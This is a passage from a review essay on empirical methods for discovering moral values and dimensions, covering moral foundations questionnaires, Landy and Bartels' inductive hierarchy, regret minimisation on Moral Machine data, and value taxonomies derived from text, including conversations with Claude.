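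Atari and colleagues also review less favourable results. One British study failed to reproduce the five factors and suggested that two, compassion and traditionalism, might account for the answers. In an earlier study, Atari, Graham and Dehghani (2020) compared Iranian and American answers by drawing networks that linked statements people answered in similar ways. The American network split into two clusters, one for care and fairness and one for loyalty, authority and purity, while the Iranian network was a single, densely connected group. A study of a short version of the questionnaire in 27 countries concluded that scores were not comparable between countries.

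Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz defended the original structure in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019). They analysed answers to the short version of the questionnaire from 30 societies and found support for at least five kinds of moral concern, although how strongly each statement was related to its kind of concern differed between WEIRD and other societies. Atari and colleagues object that dividing societies into two kinds is too crude.

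Both sides could be partly right. The same five factors might appear everywhere, while a given statement reflects its factor strongly in one country and weakly in another. The questionnaire would then lack measurement invariance, meaning that it wouldn't measure the same thing in every group. Comparing average scores across countries would be a mistake, but this wouldn't show that people have fewer than five kinds of concern. Five correlated factors can also look like two broad ones, so the British result doesn't by itself rule out finer distinctions.

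Defenders of MFT can also blame a poor fit on the questionnaire. Its makers wrote it without input from a range of cultures, and some statements are hard to translate. For example, researchers had trouble translating into Farsi the claim that some acts are wrong because they are unnatural. This reply is fair, and the second questionnaire addresses the problem with new statements and local languages. But the founders also treat the list of foundations as open. If they can always blame a poor fit on the statements and change the number of foundations, factor analysis can improve the list but can hardly count against the theory.

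### Asking what a wrongdoer would do next

Landy and Bartels studied moral violations using a method borrowed from research on how people classify animals. When people learn that robins have some biological property, they think sparrows are more likely to have it than geese are, presumably because they see robins and sparrows as closely related. Similarly, if people think that someone who pushes into a queue is also likely to insult the boss, they probably see the two offences as related.

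The researchers used seven violations of each of six moral foundations, including liberty, along with seven breaches of etiquette and seven morally neutral acts such as parasailing. They chose the violations so that their average wrongness was the same for each foundation. Otherwise participants might have inferred that people who do very bad things do other very bad things.

In the first study, 372 people made 64 judgments each. A typical question described someone who pushes ahead in a long line and asked how likely it was, from 0 to 100%, that this person would drive past an injured man on an empty road. Landy and Bartels averaged the ratings in both directions to get a relatedness score for each pair of categories:

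| | Care | Fairness | Authority | Loyalty | Etiquette | Liberty | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 60% | 52% | 56% | 52% | 53% | 45% | 37% |
| Fairness | | 63% | 57% | 55% | 53% | 46% | 35% |
| Authority | | | 68% | 55% | 56% | 40% | 38% |
| Loyalty | | | | 61% | 45% | 39% | 35% |
| Etiquette | | | | | 57% | 41% | 36% |
| Liberty | | | | | | 60% | 28% |
| Purity | | | | | | | 36% |

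Participants agreed well enough for the researchers to treat the scores as shared beliefs. In a principal component analysis that treated people rather than statements as the variables, the first eigenvalue was 4.77 times the second, above the customary threshold of 3. A hierarchical cluster analysis, which starts with each category on its own and repeatedly joins the closest groups, put care, fairness, authority, loyalty and etiquette together early. Liberty, purity and the neutral acts stayed far from them and from each other.

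The resulting hierarchy has three branches. Landy and Bartels tentatively call the largest "propriety" because its rules are mostly explicit, concern social behaviour and are taught early in life. The other two are purity and liberty. MFT instead distinguishes "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty), from "binding" ones, which hold groups together (loyalty, authority and purity).

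The purity branch is odd because participants who knew that someone had committed one purity violation put the chance of another at only 36%, slightly lower than the score for purity and care. Either the purity violations have little in common, or people consider them so rare that even someone who has committed one is unlikely to commit another.

### How the new hierarchy fared

Landy and Bartels next tested their hierarchy against one modelled on MFT. They asked 100 people which of two wrongdoers was more likely to commit a further offence. For example, they might ask whether a queue-jumper or someone who had violated purity was more likely to call the company president an idiot in an email. The MFT hierarchy predicts the purity violator, because it groups purity with authority, while the new hierarchy predicts the queue-jumper. People's choices matched the new hierarchy 61% of the time.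 Another 100 people read about one offence and chose the likelier of two others, and 74% of their choices matched the new hierarchy.

These results are harder to interpret because raters considered purity and liberty violations less common than the rest. In the second task, anyone who simply chose the more common offence would have given answers that favoured the new hierarchy.

The next study, with 367 people, dealt with this by also asking how likely each offence was when nothing was known about the person, and subtracting that figure. If participants put the chance of driving past the injured man at 30% for anyone and 65% for a queue-jumper, the queue-jumping adds 35 points. On average, knowing about one offence added 13.3 points to the estimate for another in the same branch of the new hierarchy, and 3.6 points for one in a different branch. For the MFT hierarchy, the figures were 11.6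 and 5.3. Both hierarchies therefore partly reflect people's expectations, and the new one separates related from unrelated offences somewhat better. It was also the better match for 62% of participants, though the median correlation was only 0.044.

Landy and Bartels ran 16 tests in which the new hierarchy and MFT's predicted opposite results. Seven significantly favoured the new hierarchy and none favoured MFT's, but six of the seven concerned liberty. Once the researchers had allowed for rarity, there was still good evidence that people see liberty as separate from care and fairness, but little evidence that they see purity as separate from authority and loyalty.

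The final study looks the most impressive, but it again used raw likelihoods. In it, 372 people learned of two offences and rated the likelihood of a third. The ratings of 96% of them matched the new hierarchy better than the MFT hierarchy, with a median correlation of 0.45. However, whenever the MFT hierarchy put the third offence with the first two, the third was a violation of liberty or purity, so participants who merely thought such violations rare would have given much the same answers. Landy and Bartels report that position in the hierarchy still helped predict the ratings in their first study after they controlled for frequency, but they had built the hierarchy from those same ratings.

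An earlier paper, *Inductive Ethics* (Landy and Bartels, 2016), gives the same hierarchy but calls the largest branch "obedience to rules". The two papers probably describe the same data, because their sample sizes and averages are very close, so the earlier one shouldn't count as a replication.

Landy and Bartels don't claim to have refuted MFT, because what people value differs from what they expect of others. Someone may care far more about harm than about manners and still take rudeness as a sign that a person will break other rules. The choice of materials also limits which new categories the method can find. Etiquette breaches unexpectedly joined the propriety branch, but the study could show this only because the researchers had included them as a comparison. Landy and Bartels suggest that honesty is the most likely omission. It could not have formed a branch, because they had chosen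 the violations to represent the MFT foundations.

### Fifteen dimensions from a list of 38

Honesty does appear in a study from Clearer Thinking, which makes online tools for self-reflection. In *Research Report*, Over and Greenberg began with 38 moral principles and 323 short scenarios. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, scored every scenario on every principle, and a person decided the cases where the models clearly disagreed. Over and Greenberg then asked 359 Americans to rate how immoral the acts were, about 130 acts each.

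They fitted a separate model for each participant. It predicts a rating by multiplying the scenario's score on each principle by the participant's weight for that principle, then adding the results. They allowed no negative weights, reasoning that nobody thinks an act is better because it causes more suffering. If a principle got a negative weight, they dropped it and refitted the model.

Over and Greenberg cut the 38 principles to 15 by removing those that were vague, added little accuracy or had a positive weight for few people. The 15 include dishonesty, abuse of power, property rights, prejudice, emotional pain and social taboos. On ratings left out of the fitting, the median R² (the share of the variation in a person's ratings that the model accounts for) was 0.47 and the mean 0.38. These figures are respectable for such varied judgments, but they are somewhat too high if the researchers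 used the same ratings to choose the 15 principles.

The mean is lower than the median because the model predicts some people's ratings badly. Their ratings would be the first to check for missing dimensions, but a low R² could also come from careless ratings or inaccurate scores from the language models. Asking people to rate some scenarios twice would help detect carelessness, since someone who gives the same unpredicted answer twice probably isn't careless.

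Over and Greenberg describe the framework as entirely empirical, which overstates the case. The data determined which principles survived, but the researchers had written the original 38. A principle that got no weight may also still matter to people. Physical pain dropped out because it rarely improved predictions once the other principles were in the model, though hardly anyone is indifferent to it. Similarly, more than half of the participants needed eight dimensions or fewer, but they may have cared about more. When principles overlap and weights can't be negative, many weights will be zero even for someone who cares about all 15.

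Consent is not among the 15 either, although it affected the ratings. On a 0-to-5 scale, participants rated sex between willing partners at about 0 and ignoring a partner's refusal of a particular act at about 4. The model can still predict this difference if the scores for emotional pain or abuse of power also differ between the two cases. The tool would then wrongly attribute a user's judgment to emotional pain instead of the refusal.

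One of the 15 dimensions is Christianity, which shows how closely the list depends on its American audience. This dimension combines several ideas that American Christians tend to learn together, and Over and Greenberg say researchers elsewhere would have to replace it with other religions. Even the MFT categories depended on the scenarios. In their study, people who gave weight to liberty tended to be progressive, whereas in Iyer and colleagues' data conservatives scored far above liberals on economic liberty. Over and Greenberg suspect their scenarios leaned towards protecting vulnerable groups from domination rather than protecting business from government.

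### Deriving the list from theory

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues start from a theory, morality-as-cooperation, which holds that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They find these problems using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. The theory derives family values from helping relatives, group loyalty from working together, and reciprocity from trading favours. It derives four more domains from conflicts over resources: bravery in those who compete, deference in those who yield, fairness in dividing what is disputed, and respect for property.

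The theory also predicts that these seven combine to form more complex values. Filial piety, for example, would combine family values with deference. Seven domains give 21 possible pairs, and Curry and colleagues proposed a value for each pair and found an example of each value in existing writing. Unlike factor analysis, this approach can name a consideration before anyone has collected answers about it. But finding one example for each pair is an easy test to pass, because a researcher can keep looking. Such an example also doesn't show that the combination affects judgments in a way its parts do not.

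If the seven domains together express filial piety, it isn't a missing dimension in the strict sense. But software that adds up seven scores could still get it wrong. People might see disobeying a parent as worse than disloyalty to family and disobedience added together, and then the software would need a term for the combination.

Judgments that seem unrelated to cooperation are harder for morality-as-cooperation to explain. In one of Over and Greenberg's scenarios, a man cooks and eats his dog after a car has killed it. Of the 118 people who rated the scenario, 26% gave it the highest possible score for immorality. This can count as a purity violation under MFT, but morality-as-cooperation has no separate purity domain.

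### What can't emerge from the answers

Factor analysis also misses moral considerations on which everyone agrees, and better coverage wouldn't fix this. Factors describe differences between people. If every respondent fully agrees that it is wrong to torture a child for fun, nobody is above average on that statement. A correlation measures whether people who are above average on one statement also tend to be above average on another, so this statement can't help form a factor. Yet it expresses one of the firmest moral convictions people have.

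Ordinary item selection can remove a value that everyone shares before the main study begins. Atari and colleagues, for example, looked for statements that nearly everyone endorsed or nearly everyone rejected, and considered discarding them. Discarding such statements is sensible when the purpose is to measure how people differ.

The other two designs partly avoid this problem. Landy and Bartels needed their participants to agree, since they were mapping shared beliefs. Over and Greenberg compared one person's ratings across many scenarios, so a principle to which everyone gives the same weight can still show up if some scenarios violate it and others don't. Neither design can detect a consideration that the researchers never wrote into the materials. Atari and colleagues invited participants in their first sample to comment on unclear statements. A second box asking what the statements had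 left out would be easy to add.

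## Choice experiments: finding missing principles in the Moral Machine data

In a choice experiment, people choose between concrete options, and researchers then work out which features influenced their choices. Participants don't have to rate statements about their values, so their choices can reveal considerations that nobody thought to ask about, as long as the options differ in those considerations.

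The largest choice experiment on morality is the Moral Machine, an online game that Awad and colleagues presented in 2018. Players see a self-driving car that will kill one of two groups, and they decide whether it should stay on course or swerve. The groups are drawn from twenty types of character, including girls, old men, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. Pedestrians may be crossing legally, illegally, or where there is no signal. People in more than two hundred countries made roughly forty million decisions.

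Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used these decisions to find principles that a simple model of moral choice had left out. Their method works as follows:

1. Fit a simple, readable model to the choices.
2. Train a neural network to predict the same choices.
3. List the dilemmas where the two predictions differ most.
4. Look for something these dilemmas have in common, name it, and add it to the simple model as a new feature.
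5. Refit the simple model and repeat until it predicts about as well as the network.

"Regret" refers to the errors the simple model could have avoided, which are those on choices that the network shows to be predictable.

### The two models

Agrawal and colleagues analysed 15,226,477 decisions about an empty car that must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their simple model gives each group a value:

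*v* = Σ *uᵢlᵢ* + Σ *λₘfₘ*.

Here *lᵢ* is the number of characters of type *i* in the group and *uᵢ* is the weight of one such character. The second sum covers principles that don't depend on who dies. If principle *m* applies to the group, *fₘ* is 1, otherwise it is 0, and *λₘ* is the strength of the principle. The probability that a person saves the left group is

P(left) = exp(*v*_left) / (exp(*v*_left) + exp(*v*_right)).

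The researchers began with two principles, one against making the car swerve and one against saving people who are crossing illegally. They called their model the hybrid model because it combines these rules with the value of the characters.

The network had 42 inputs: the number of each of the twenty characters on the left, the number of each on the right, the side the car was heading for, and the crossing signal. The hybrid model used the same information but could only add it up, while the network could combine its inputs in any way. The network had over three thousand parameters, and the hybrid model had 22.

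### Why the network can be a better critic than the data

The obvious way to find missing features is to look at the dilemmas where the simple model's predictions are furthest from what people chose. The trouble is that the observed choices contain noise. Let *f*(*x*) be the true share of people who would save the left group in dilemma *x*, *g*(*x*) the simple model's prediction, and *y* the observed share. If *y* = *f*(*x*) + *ε*, where the noise *ε* averages zero and has variance *σ*², then

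E[(*y* − *g*)²] = E[(*f* − *g*)²] + *σ*².

The first term on the right is the simple model's real error, which is what the researchers want to find. For the network's prediction *f̂*, the corresponding equation is

E[(*f̂* − *g*)²] = E[(*f* − *g*)²] + 2E[(*f* − *g*)(*f̂* − *f*)] + E[(*f̂* − *f*)²].

If the two models' errors average zero and are unrelated, the middle term is zero. The network is then the better basis for criticism when its own squared error, E[(*f̂* − *f*)²], is below *σ*².

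Suppose the simple model is typically off by 10 percentage points, and 25 people answer each dilemma. If opinion is split almost evenly, sampling noise in the observed share is also about 10 points. The average squared difference between the simple model and the data is then 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and half of it is noise. If the network is typically off by 3 points, the average squared difference between the simple model and the network is 0.01 + 0.0009 = 0.0109, and more than 90% of it comes from the simple model's error.

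Looking at the largest differences first makes noise a bigger problem. The largest of 100 normally distributed errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of a million is nearly 5. As the number of different dilemmas grows, more of the largest differences are therefore due to noise.

The middle term matters when the two models make the same mistakes, because it is then negative and makes Agrawal and colleagues' general condition, that the last two terms sum to less than *σ*², easier to meet. In the extreme case, the network makes exactly the same predictions as the simple model. The condition then holds, but there are no disagreements to inspect, however wrong both models are.

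Nobody can check the condition directly, because the true shares are unknown. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that they had enough data once the network predicted new dilemmas better than the simple model. In their preliminary paper, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), this took more than 100,000 decisions, far more than most laboratory studies collect.

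### A dilemma with an impossible answer

In the dilemma where the hybrid model differed most from the data, a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive. It can swerve and kill a dog and three cats instead. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 people let the car kill the humans. The hybrid model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%.

Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, each with equal numbers of humans and animals, no signal, and at least fifty answers. In those, 11.3% to 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans. They concluded that the data for the odd dilemma were noisy and that the model didn't need correcting. Someone who started from the largest error in the data might have added a principle that favours pets over people.

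Sampling noise can't explain this case, though, because with 649 independent answers, chance should move the share by only three or four points either way. The cause was more likely a fault in recording the answers, or many answers from one source. Other large errors look just as suspicious, such as a dilemma in which none of 1,124 people chose to kill the left group. The network was useful here because it had learned from many similar dilemmas, so one corrupted record had little influence on its prediction.

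In the dilemma with the second-largest error, an old woman and a pregnant woman are crossing illegally in the car's path, and a dog and a cat are crossing legally on the other side. The hybrid model predicted that 59.1% of people would choose to kill the women, but only 5.1% of 924 people did. The network predicted 25.8%, and in 12 similar dilemmas the share ranged from 14.7% to 35.8%. The hybrid model's prediction was therefore too high, but by less than the 5.1% figure suggests.

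### Four rounds of new features

The hybrid model and the network disagreed most on dilemmas in which a human was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally on the other side. Most people saved the human, but the hybrid model often predicted that they would save the animal.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a woman's weight is 1.5 higher than a cat's, the penalty for crossing illegally is 1, and the penalty for making the car swerve is 0.8. With both penalties, the woman's side scores 0.3 lower than the cat's, and the model predicts that only 43% of people will save her. Raising the woman's weight would correct this prediction but distort predictions for dilemmas in which she faces other humans. Adding a separate principle with a weight of 1.5, which applies only when humans face animals, raises the prediction to 77% without affecting those dilemmas.

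The researchers added this principle, along with one that favours the young when the two groups differ in age. In the second round they added contrasts such as doctors or pregnant women against other humans, and divided age more finely. In the third and fourth rounds they added combinations of these contrasts with the crossing signal and the direction of the car. The table gives the results for dilemmas not used in the fitting. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case of one outcome higher than a randomly chosen case of the other, so 0.5 is chance.

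| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| Round 1: main contrasts | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| Round 2: more contrasts | 0.764 | 0.825 |
| Round 3: two-way combinations | 0.764 | 0.829 |
| Round 4: three-way combinations | 0.768 | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 0.768 | 0.833 |
| Ceiling | 0.804 | 0.890 |

Four rounds raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, but even a perfect model of average opinion would often be wrong, because people disagree. If 70% save the left group, the best possible guess is wrong 30% of the time. To estimate the accuracy ceiling, the researchers used each dilemma's most common choice as the prediction, but they took that choice from the same data they were evaluating, which makes the ceiling too high. For example, a dilemma that only one person answered counts as perfectly predictable. The 3.6-point gap between the network and the ceiling therefore doesn't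 show that there are more principles to find.

An automatic search did worse, with accuracy never exceeding 0.759. Agrawal and colleagues started from 1,562 features, the original ones and their two-way and three-way combinations, and repeatedly removed those whose weights might be zero. A person looking at the pictures sees immediately that a dilemma sets humans against animals, but a formula has to combine about twenty inputs to detect this, so the search could not build the feature from combinations of two or three.

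The final model is harder to interpret than its creators suggest. It has roughly 200 weights, and some are misleading when read alone. The weight for a man is 0.339 and the weight for a dog is 0.333, although people overwhelmingly save men over dogs. The humans-versus-animals principle, with a weight of 1.034, accounts for most of that preference.

### Three predictions tested on new people

Some patterns found by searching a large data set will be accidental, so Agrawal and colleagues preregistered three experiments, recording their predictions before collecting the data. They recruited 2,086 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person judged 28 dilemmas, of which 14 tested the predictions and the rest were filler or attention checks.

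Once the model included a preference for humans over animals, it overestimated how often people would save criminals over animals. In the first experiment, the researchers tested this by asking people whether to save a dog or one of four humans: a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They varied the signal and who was in the car's path, and collected 326 judgments per dilemma. People saved criminals 63% to 78% of the time and the other humans 79% to 91% of the time. All 18 comparisons were significant, with gaps of 9 to 24 points. In the original data the gaps were 22 to 35 points, and in some conditions a majority saved the animal.

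Agrawal and colleagues call this pattern criminal dehumanisation, meaning that people deny criminals a protection they give to other humans. The experiment confirms the pattern but not this explanation, since people would also save criminals less often if they valued them less. The researchers reply that they still needed the exception even though their model already gave criminals a low weight. A direct test would compare how often people save criminals and homeless men, both when the alternative is saving a dog and when it is saving another human. If the criminals' disadvantage were larger against the dog, a low weight alone couldn't explain it. The test wouldn't show whether such a pattern deserves any moral weight.

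The second experiment concerned children who cross illegally. People chose whether to save a child or an old person, either with just those two or with an ordinary adult added to each side. In a model that adds up weights, the two adults cancel out, so the share who save the child should not change. It did change in the Moral Machine data, mainly when the child's side was crossing illegally. For example, 64% saved a boy who was alone in the car's path, but only 52% saved him when he was with a man. The researchers suggest that people excuse children who break the rule because they don't know better, and that an adult in the group removes this excuse.

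They predicted a significant difference in the four comparisons with illegal crossing and none in the other eight. Two of these twelve predictions failed. One of the four expected differences was not significant (*p* = 0.152), and one of the other eight comparisons did show a significant difference (*p* = 0.013). The second failure is not very surprising, since eight independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive about a third of the time. But the unexpected difference was 6 points, and the expected ones ranged from 5 to 8 points. These results are only weak evidence that the effect depends on illegal crossing.

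The direction of the effect is also unclear. According to the paper's text, people penalised children less when the children were alone, which matches the Moral Machine data. But the column headings in the results table imply that people saved children more often when an adult was present. The headings are probably swapped, but the significance tests can't confirm this because they don't depend on the direction.

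The third experiment used dilemmas with no signal, so nobody could tell who was crossing legally. It compared men with women and large people with athletes. When a woman or an athlete was in the car's path, the researchers expected the share of participants who saved that person to equal the average of the shares for legal and illegal crossing. They expected it to be below that average for men and large people, who were saved less often. All eight predictions held. Without a signal, 14% of participants saved a man in the car's path, compared with an average of 25% for legal and illegal crossing. For a woman, the figures were 55% and 50%, which did not differ significantly.

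Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt only to those they would rather save. But part of the effect may come from measuring it in percentages. Suppose 45% of people save a man who is crossing legally and 5% save one who is crossing illegally. The average of these shares is 25%, but the choice model predicts 17% for a man whose value is halfway between the two. This gap is much smaller for shares near 50%, so a model that treated men and women alike could still produce some asymmetry.

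In all three experiments, the researchers made the pictures with the Moral Machine website's design tool. The results therefore show that the patterns recur among new people, but not that they extend beyond this game.

### How new were the principles?

The contrasts between humans and animals and between old and young were two of six that the Moral Machine's designers had deliberately varied. The others were sex, fitness, status and number. The game didn't tell participants about the contrasts, so recovering two of them is a useful check that the method can find something real. But the researchers then added all six at once, although only two were clear from the first round of errors.

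The later features are better candidates for discoveries because the designers had not planned a contrast between criminals and animals, or an exception for children without an adult. Still, the new principles combine things the designers had recorded, since "criminal" was one of the twenty characters and the crossing signal was an input. The hybrid model couldn't express these principles because it only added weights, so one could also describe them as corrections to its formula. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may be the wrong form for the model.

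The method cannot find a consideration that is missing from the network's inputs. In the hospital example, a network that received only the scores for harm and fairness would make the same prediction for both cases. The simple model does too, so the two models would agree, and a researcher following the method would treat the effect of consent as noise and pass over the cases. Researchers who use a network as the critic should therefore also compare the simple model with the data, and check whether the largest errors recur in similar cases or with new participants.

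Some influences on these choices lie outside the 42 inputs. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* describes seven studies modelled on the Moral Machine, with more than 12,000 decisions from people in the United States and Denmark. Among other things, the studies test how the perspective from which people consider the dilemma affects their decisions. The network also had no information about the participants, so if a feature made half of them more likely to save a group and the other half less likely, the two effects could cancel out.

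Starting from moral theories can narrow the search even further. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* built moral profiles of 51,122 Moral Machine respondents by counting how often their choices followed principles from established theories. It left out social status, sex and fitness because the theories don't distinguish people on those grounds. This makes sense for measuring agreement with the theories, but it means the profiles can't show whether people treat athletes and large people differently.

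### Handing the steps to language models

The original method needs an enormous data set to train the network, and a person has to search the errors for patterns. Researchers have since tried to remove both requirements, though mostly outside morality.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, replaced the specially trained network with Centaur, a language model that they had trained further on more than ten million choices from 160 psychological experiments. They applied it to a study in which fewer than 100 people chose between two products using ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and follow the best expert only to break a tie. The researchers looked at the ten choices where Centaur's predictions most outperformed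 this rule. In these choices, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but with one from a more reliable expert.

A weighted average of the two strategies fixed this. The Akaike information criterion, which measures fit and penalises extra parameters, fell from 181.7 to 71.7. Lower is better, and Centaur scored 72.5. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur's predictions on Moral Machine choices, but did not use the model there to look for missing principles.

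In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) then automated the inspection of errors in the same product task. A language model, Qwen3-32B, receives the simple model's code and the choices that Centaur predicts better, and rewrites the code. After five rounds the average score was 80.72, and the best model reached 71.73. Scores varied considerably between runs (a standard deviation of 17), so a principle that turns up in only one run deserves suspicion. Many runs added an extra weight for the most reliable expert, but as in the Moral Machine study, this was a new way of combining inputs that the model already had.

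Automation also removes a safeguard. Agrawal and colleagues argued that a person who names each feature can reject one that makes no psychological sense. They cited medical-imaging networks that had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. But people bring their own biases to the task, and may most easily notice the contrasts they already know.

A language model can also propose features for cases described in words, so researchers don't need a fixed set of inputs. In *Morality is Contextual* (2025), a language model extracts yes-or-no features from each scenario, such as whether the victim consented or whether the agent had any alternative. A second model learns how much weight to give each feature when assigning the scenario to a "moral context". This second model was correct 82% of the time, compared with 46% for logistic regression and 54% for another standard classifier.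 This approach could have added consent to the features used by the hospital software. But the weights show which features help to sort scenarios into contexts, and those features may not affect anyone's judgment. To find out whether consent does, researchers would still need an experiment that varies consent alone.

Better features won't help if people don't make moral decisions by adding up weighted features. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about who should receive a kidney, found reasons to doubt that weighted sums describe moral decisions. It also found existing models based on explicit decision rules insufficient. If people don't reason in weighted sums, some principles that seem to be missing may be artifacts of modeling their decisions that way.

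More flexible models can also be inspected. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small network, of the kind used in language models, on Moral Machine decisions. Its accuracy was 77.1%, which isn't directly comparable with the earlier 76.8% because it was measured on a different selection of the data. They then used 20,000 artificial dilemmas to estimate how much each character's presence changed the network's preference for a group. A pregnant woman raised it by 12 percentage points, while a criminal lowered it by 10 and a cat by 5. Attention patterns related to criminality were concentrated in the first of the network's two layers, and those related to the difference between humans and animals in the second.

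A quite different model thus also gives criminals low standing, so the choice model's formula is less likely to be the cause. This is not independent evidence about people, however, because both models were trained on data from the same game. Goel and colleagues also fixed the list of character types in advance, so examining their network can show how it uses the category "criminal" but not whether another category is missing.

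## Text: values derived from opinions, dilemmas and conversations with assistants

The Moral Machine's dilemmas were built from preset elements, so its data could only reveal principles about characters, signals and lanes. People who explain a view in their own words can mention things no researcher had thought of. Someone writing about a lockdown, for example, may bring up loneliness, bankruptcy or the wish to see a parent. Several research groups have therefore derived lists of values from text, and language models now let them do this with hundreds of thousands of texts.

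### From phrases to a hierarchy

The studies differ in detail, but the usual procedure is as follows:

1. A person or a language model reads each text and writes down the values in it as short phrases, such as "patient autonomy".
2. A neural network turns each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that places phrases with similar meanings close together.
3. A clustering algorithm groups phrases whose embeddings are close.
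4. A person or a language model names each group.
5. The researchers treat the group names as new phrases and repeat steps 2 to 4 until only a few broad groups remain.

Researchers often measure closeness by cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, this is *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The most common clustering algorithm, k-means, starts with *k* provisional centres. It assigns every phrase to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its phrases' embeddings, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

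The researchers choose *k*, and the algorithm returns *k* groups even if the phrases are spread evenly. Embeddings also reflect how people use words, which may differ from how they judge cases. "Obedience" and "disobedience" can lie close together because they occur in similar sentences. Phrases in the same group therefore probably concern the same topic, but people may respond to them differently.

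### Reading the opinions least like those already read

In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues have people read opinions and name the values in them. Their method, Axies (Greek for "values"), is designed to find the values that matter in a particular context. Three people each list values while reading, then merge their lists. Tens of thousands of opinions are too many for a person to read, so software selects which one each person sees next.

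For each unread opinion, the software calculates the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) to every opinion that anyone in the group has seen, and to every value that this reader has written down. The smallest of these distances is the opinion's score, and the reader gets the opinion with the highest score:

next opinion = arg max*ₒ* min*ₛ* *d*(*o*, *s*),

where *o* runs over the unread opinions and *s* over the opinions and values already on record. Suppose the group has read one opinion about nursing homes and one about shops. An unread opinion about hospitals is 0.2 away from the first and 0.7 from the second, so it scores 0.2. An opinion about church services is 0.5 and 0.6 away, so it scores 0.5 and comes up next.

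Readers add or revise values as they go, and stop when several opinions in a row lead to no changes. The process took a little over an hour on average and produced 11 to 13 values per person. When the group merges its lists, the software shows the two most similar values first, and the group decides whether to combine them, reword them or keep both.

Liscio and colleagues tried this on two collections of opinions that Dutch citizens wrote in spring 2020 while advising on government policy. One had 59,461 opinions on relaxing COVID-19 measures, and the other had 3,221 on the future energy supply of one municipality. Two groups of three researchers each made one list of values per topic, and each list has between 9 and 14 values. The COVID-19 lists include mental health, economic security and "acceptance of misbehavior", and the energy lists include landscape preservation, energy independence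 and distrust of big companies and government.

### How the new lists compared with Schwartz's

Two policy experts and 72 crowd workers then evaluated the lists and, for comparison, the ten Schwartz values. This brought the number of participants to 80.

Without knowing which list each value came from, the experts rated how much knowing citizens' preferences about that value would help a policy maker. For energy policy, the energy values scored far higher than the Schwartz values, with a Cliff's delta of 0.92. (Cliff's delta is the chance that a random value from one list outscores a random value from the other, minus the chance of the reverse.) For COVID-19 policy, the new values also scored higher, with a delta of 0.66. A list made from opinions about energy should score higher for energy policy, so this mainly confirms that the method does what its designers intended. Two of the more clearly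 moral entries on the energy lists, "representation" and "equal opportunities", averaged below 3 out of 5.

The crowd workers labelled 100 opinions from each context, with three workers per opinion and list. They agreed more when using the new lists (*p* = 0.02 for COVID-19 and 0.03 for energy), although agreement was low for every list. They also applied the new labels more often. The energy lists are longer than Schwartz's, which may explain part of that difference, but workers also used the COVID-19 lists more, and those have 11 and 9 values. However, the workers found the Schwartz values clearer than the energy values.

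Liscio and colleagues also checked whether the two groups' lists were consistent. For each pair of values, they calculated the share of opinions with either label that had both. Every value overlapped with at least one value on the other group's list. For example, "fairness" on one energy list corresponded to "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits" on the other. This is a lenient standard, since a single shared opinion counts as overlap, and the researchers judged the result by eye, without a statistical test. The six list-makers were also much alike, as all did research related to values, lived in the Netherlands and were aged 20 to 35.

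It is also unclear whether the selection rule helps. Liscio and colleagues suggest comparing Axies with a version that shows opinions in no special order, but did not make this comparison. An opinion can be far from all the others because it expresses a rare value, or just because it is oddly worded or off topic.

### Values in conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, used a model instead of human readers and worked on a much larger scale. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, started with 700,000 conversations between users and Claude from one week in February 2025. A model removed those with mainly factual answers, leaving 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and listed the values the assistant had shown, naming each value in one to four words.

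Huang and colleagues define a value broadly, as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response. If a user complains that their job doesn't suit them, an assistant that suggests reshaping the role shows "personal agency", and one that suggests using the job to learn new skills shows "professional growth". As examples, the researchers also used their prompts to have a model list the values in a few public chatbot conversations. In one, a user wanted proof that currency trading violates Islamic law, and the chatbot replied that scholars disagree. The listed values were epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. In another, the chatbot shortened the title of a listing for artificial desserts, and the listed values were helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence.

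This produced 3,307 different values, which the researchers arranged in groups of 266, 26 and finally 5:

| Group | Share of all mentions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | quality, efficiency, use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | careful reasoning, gaining and testing knowledge |
| Social | 21.4% | relationships, community, respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | safety, security, ethical treatment |
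| Personal | 11.1% | growth, self-expression, well-being |

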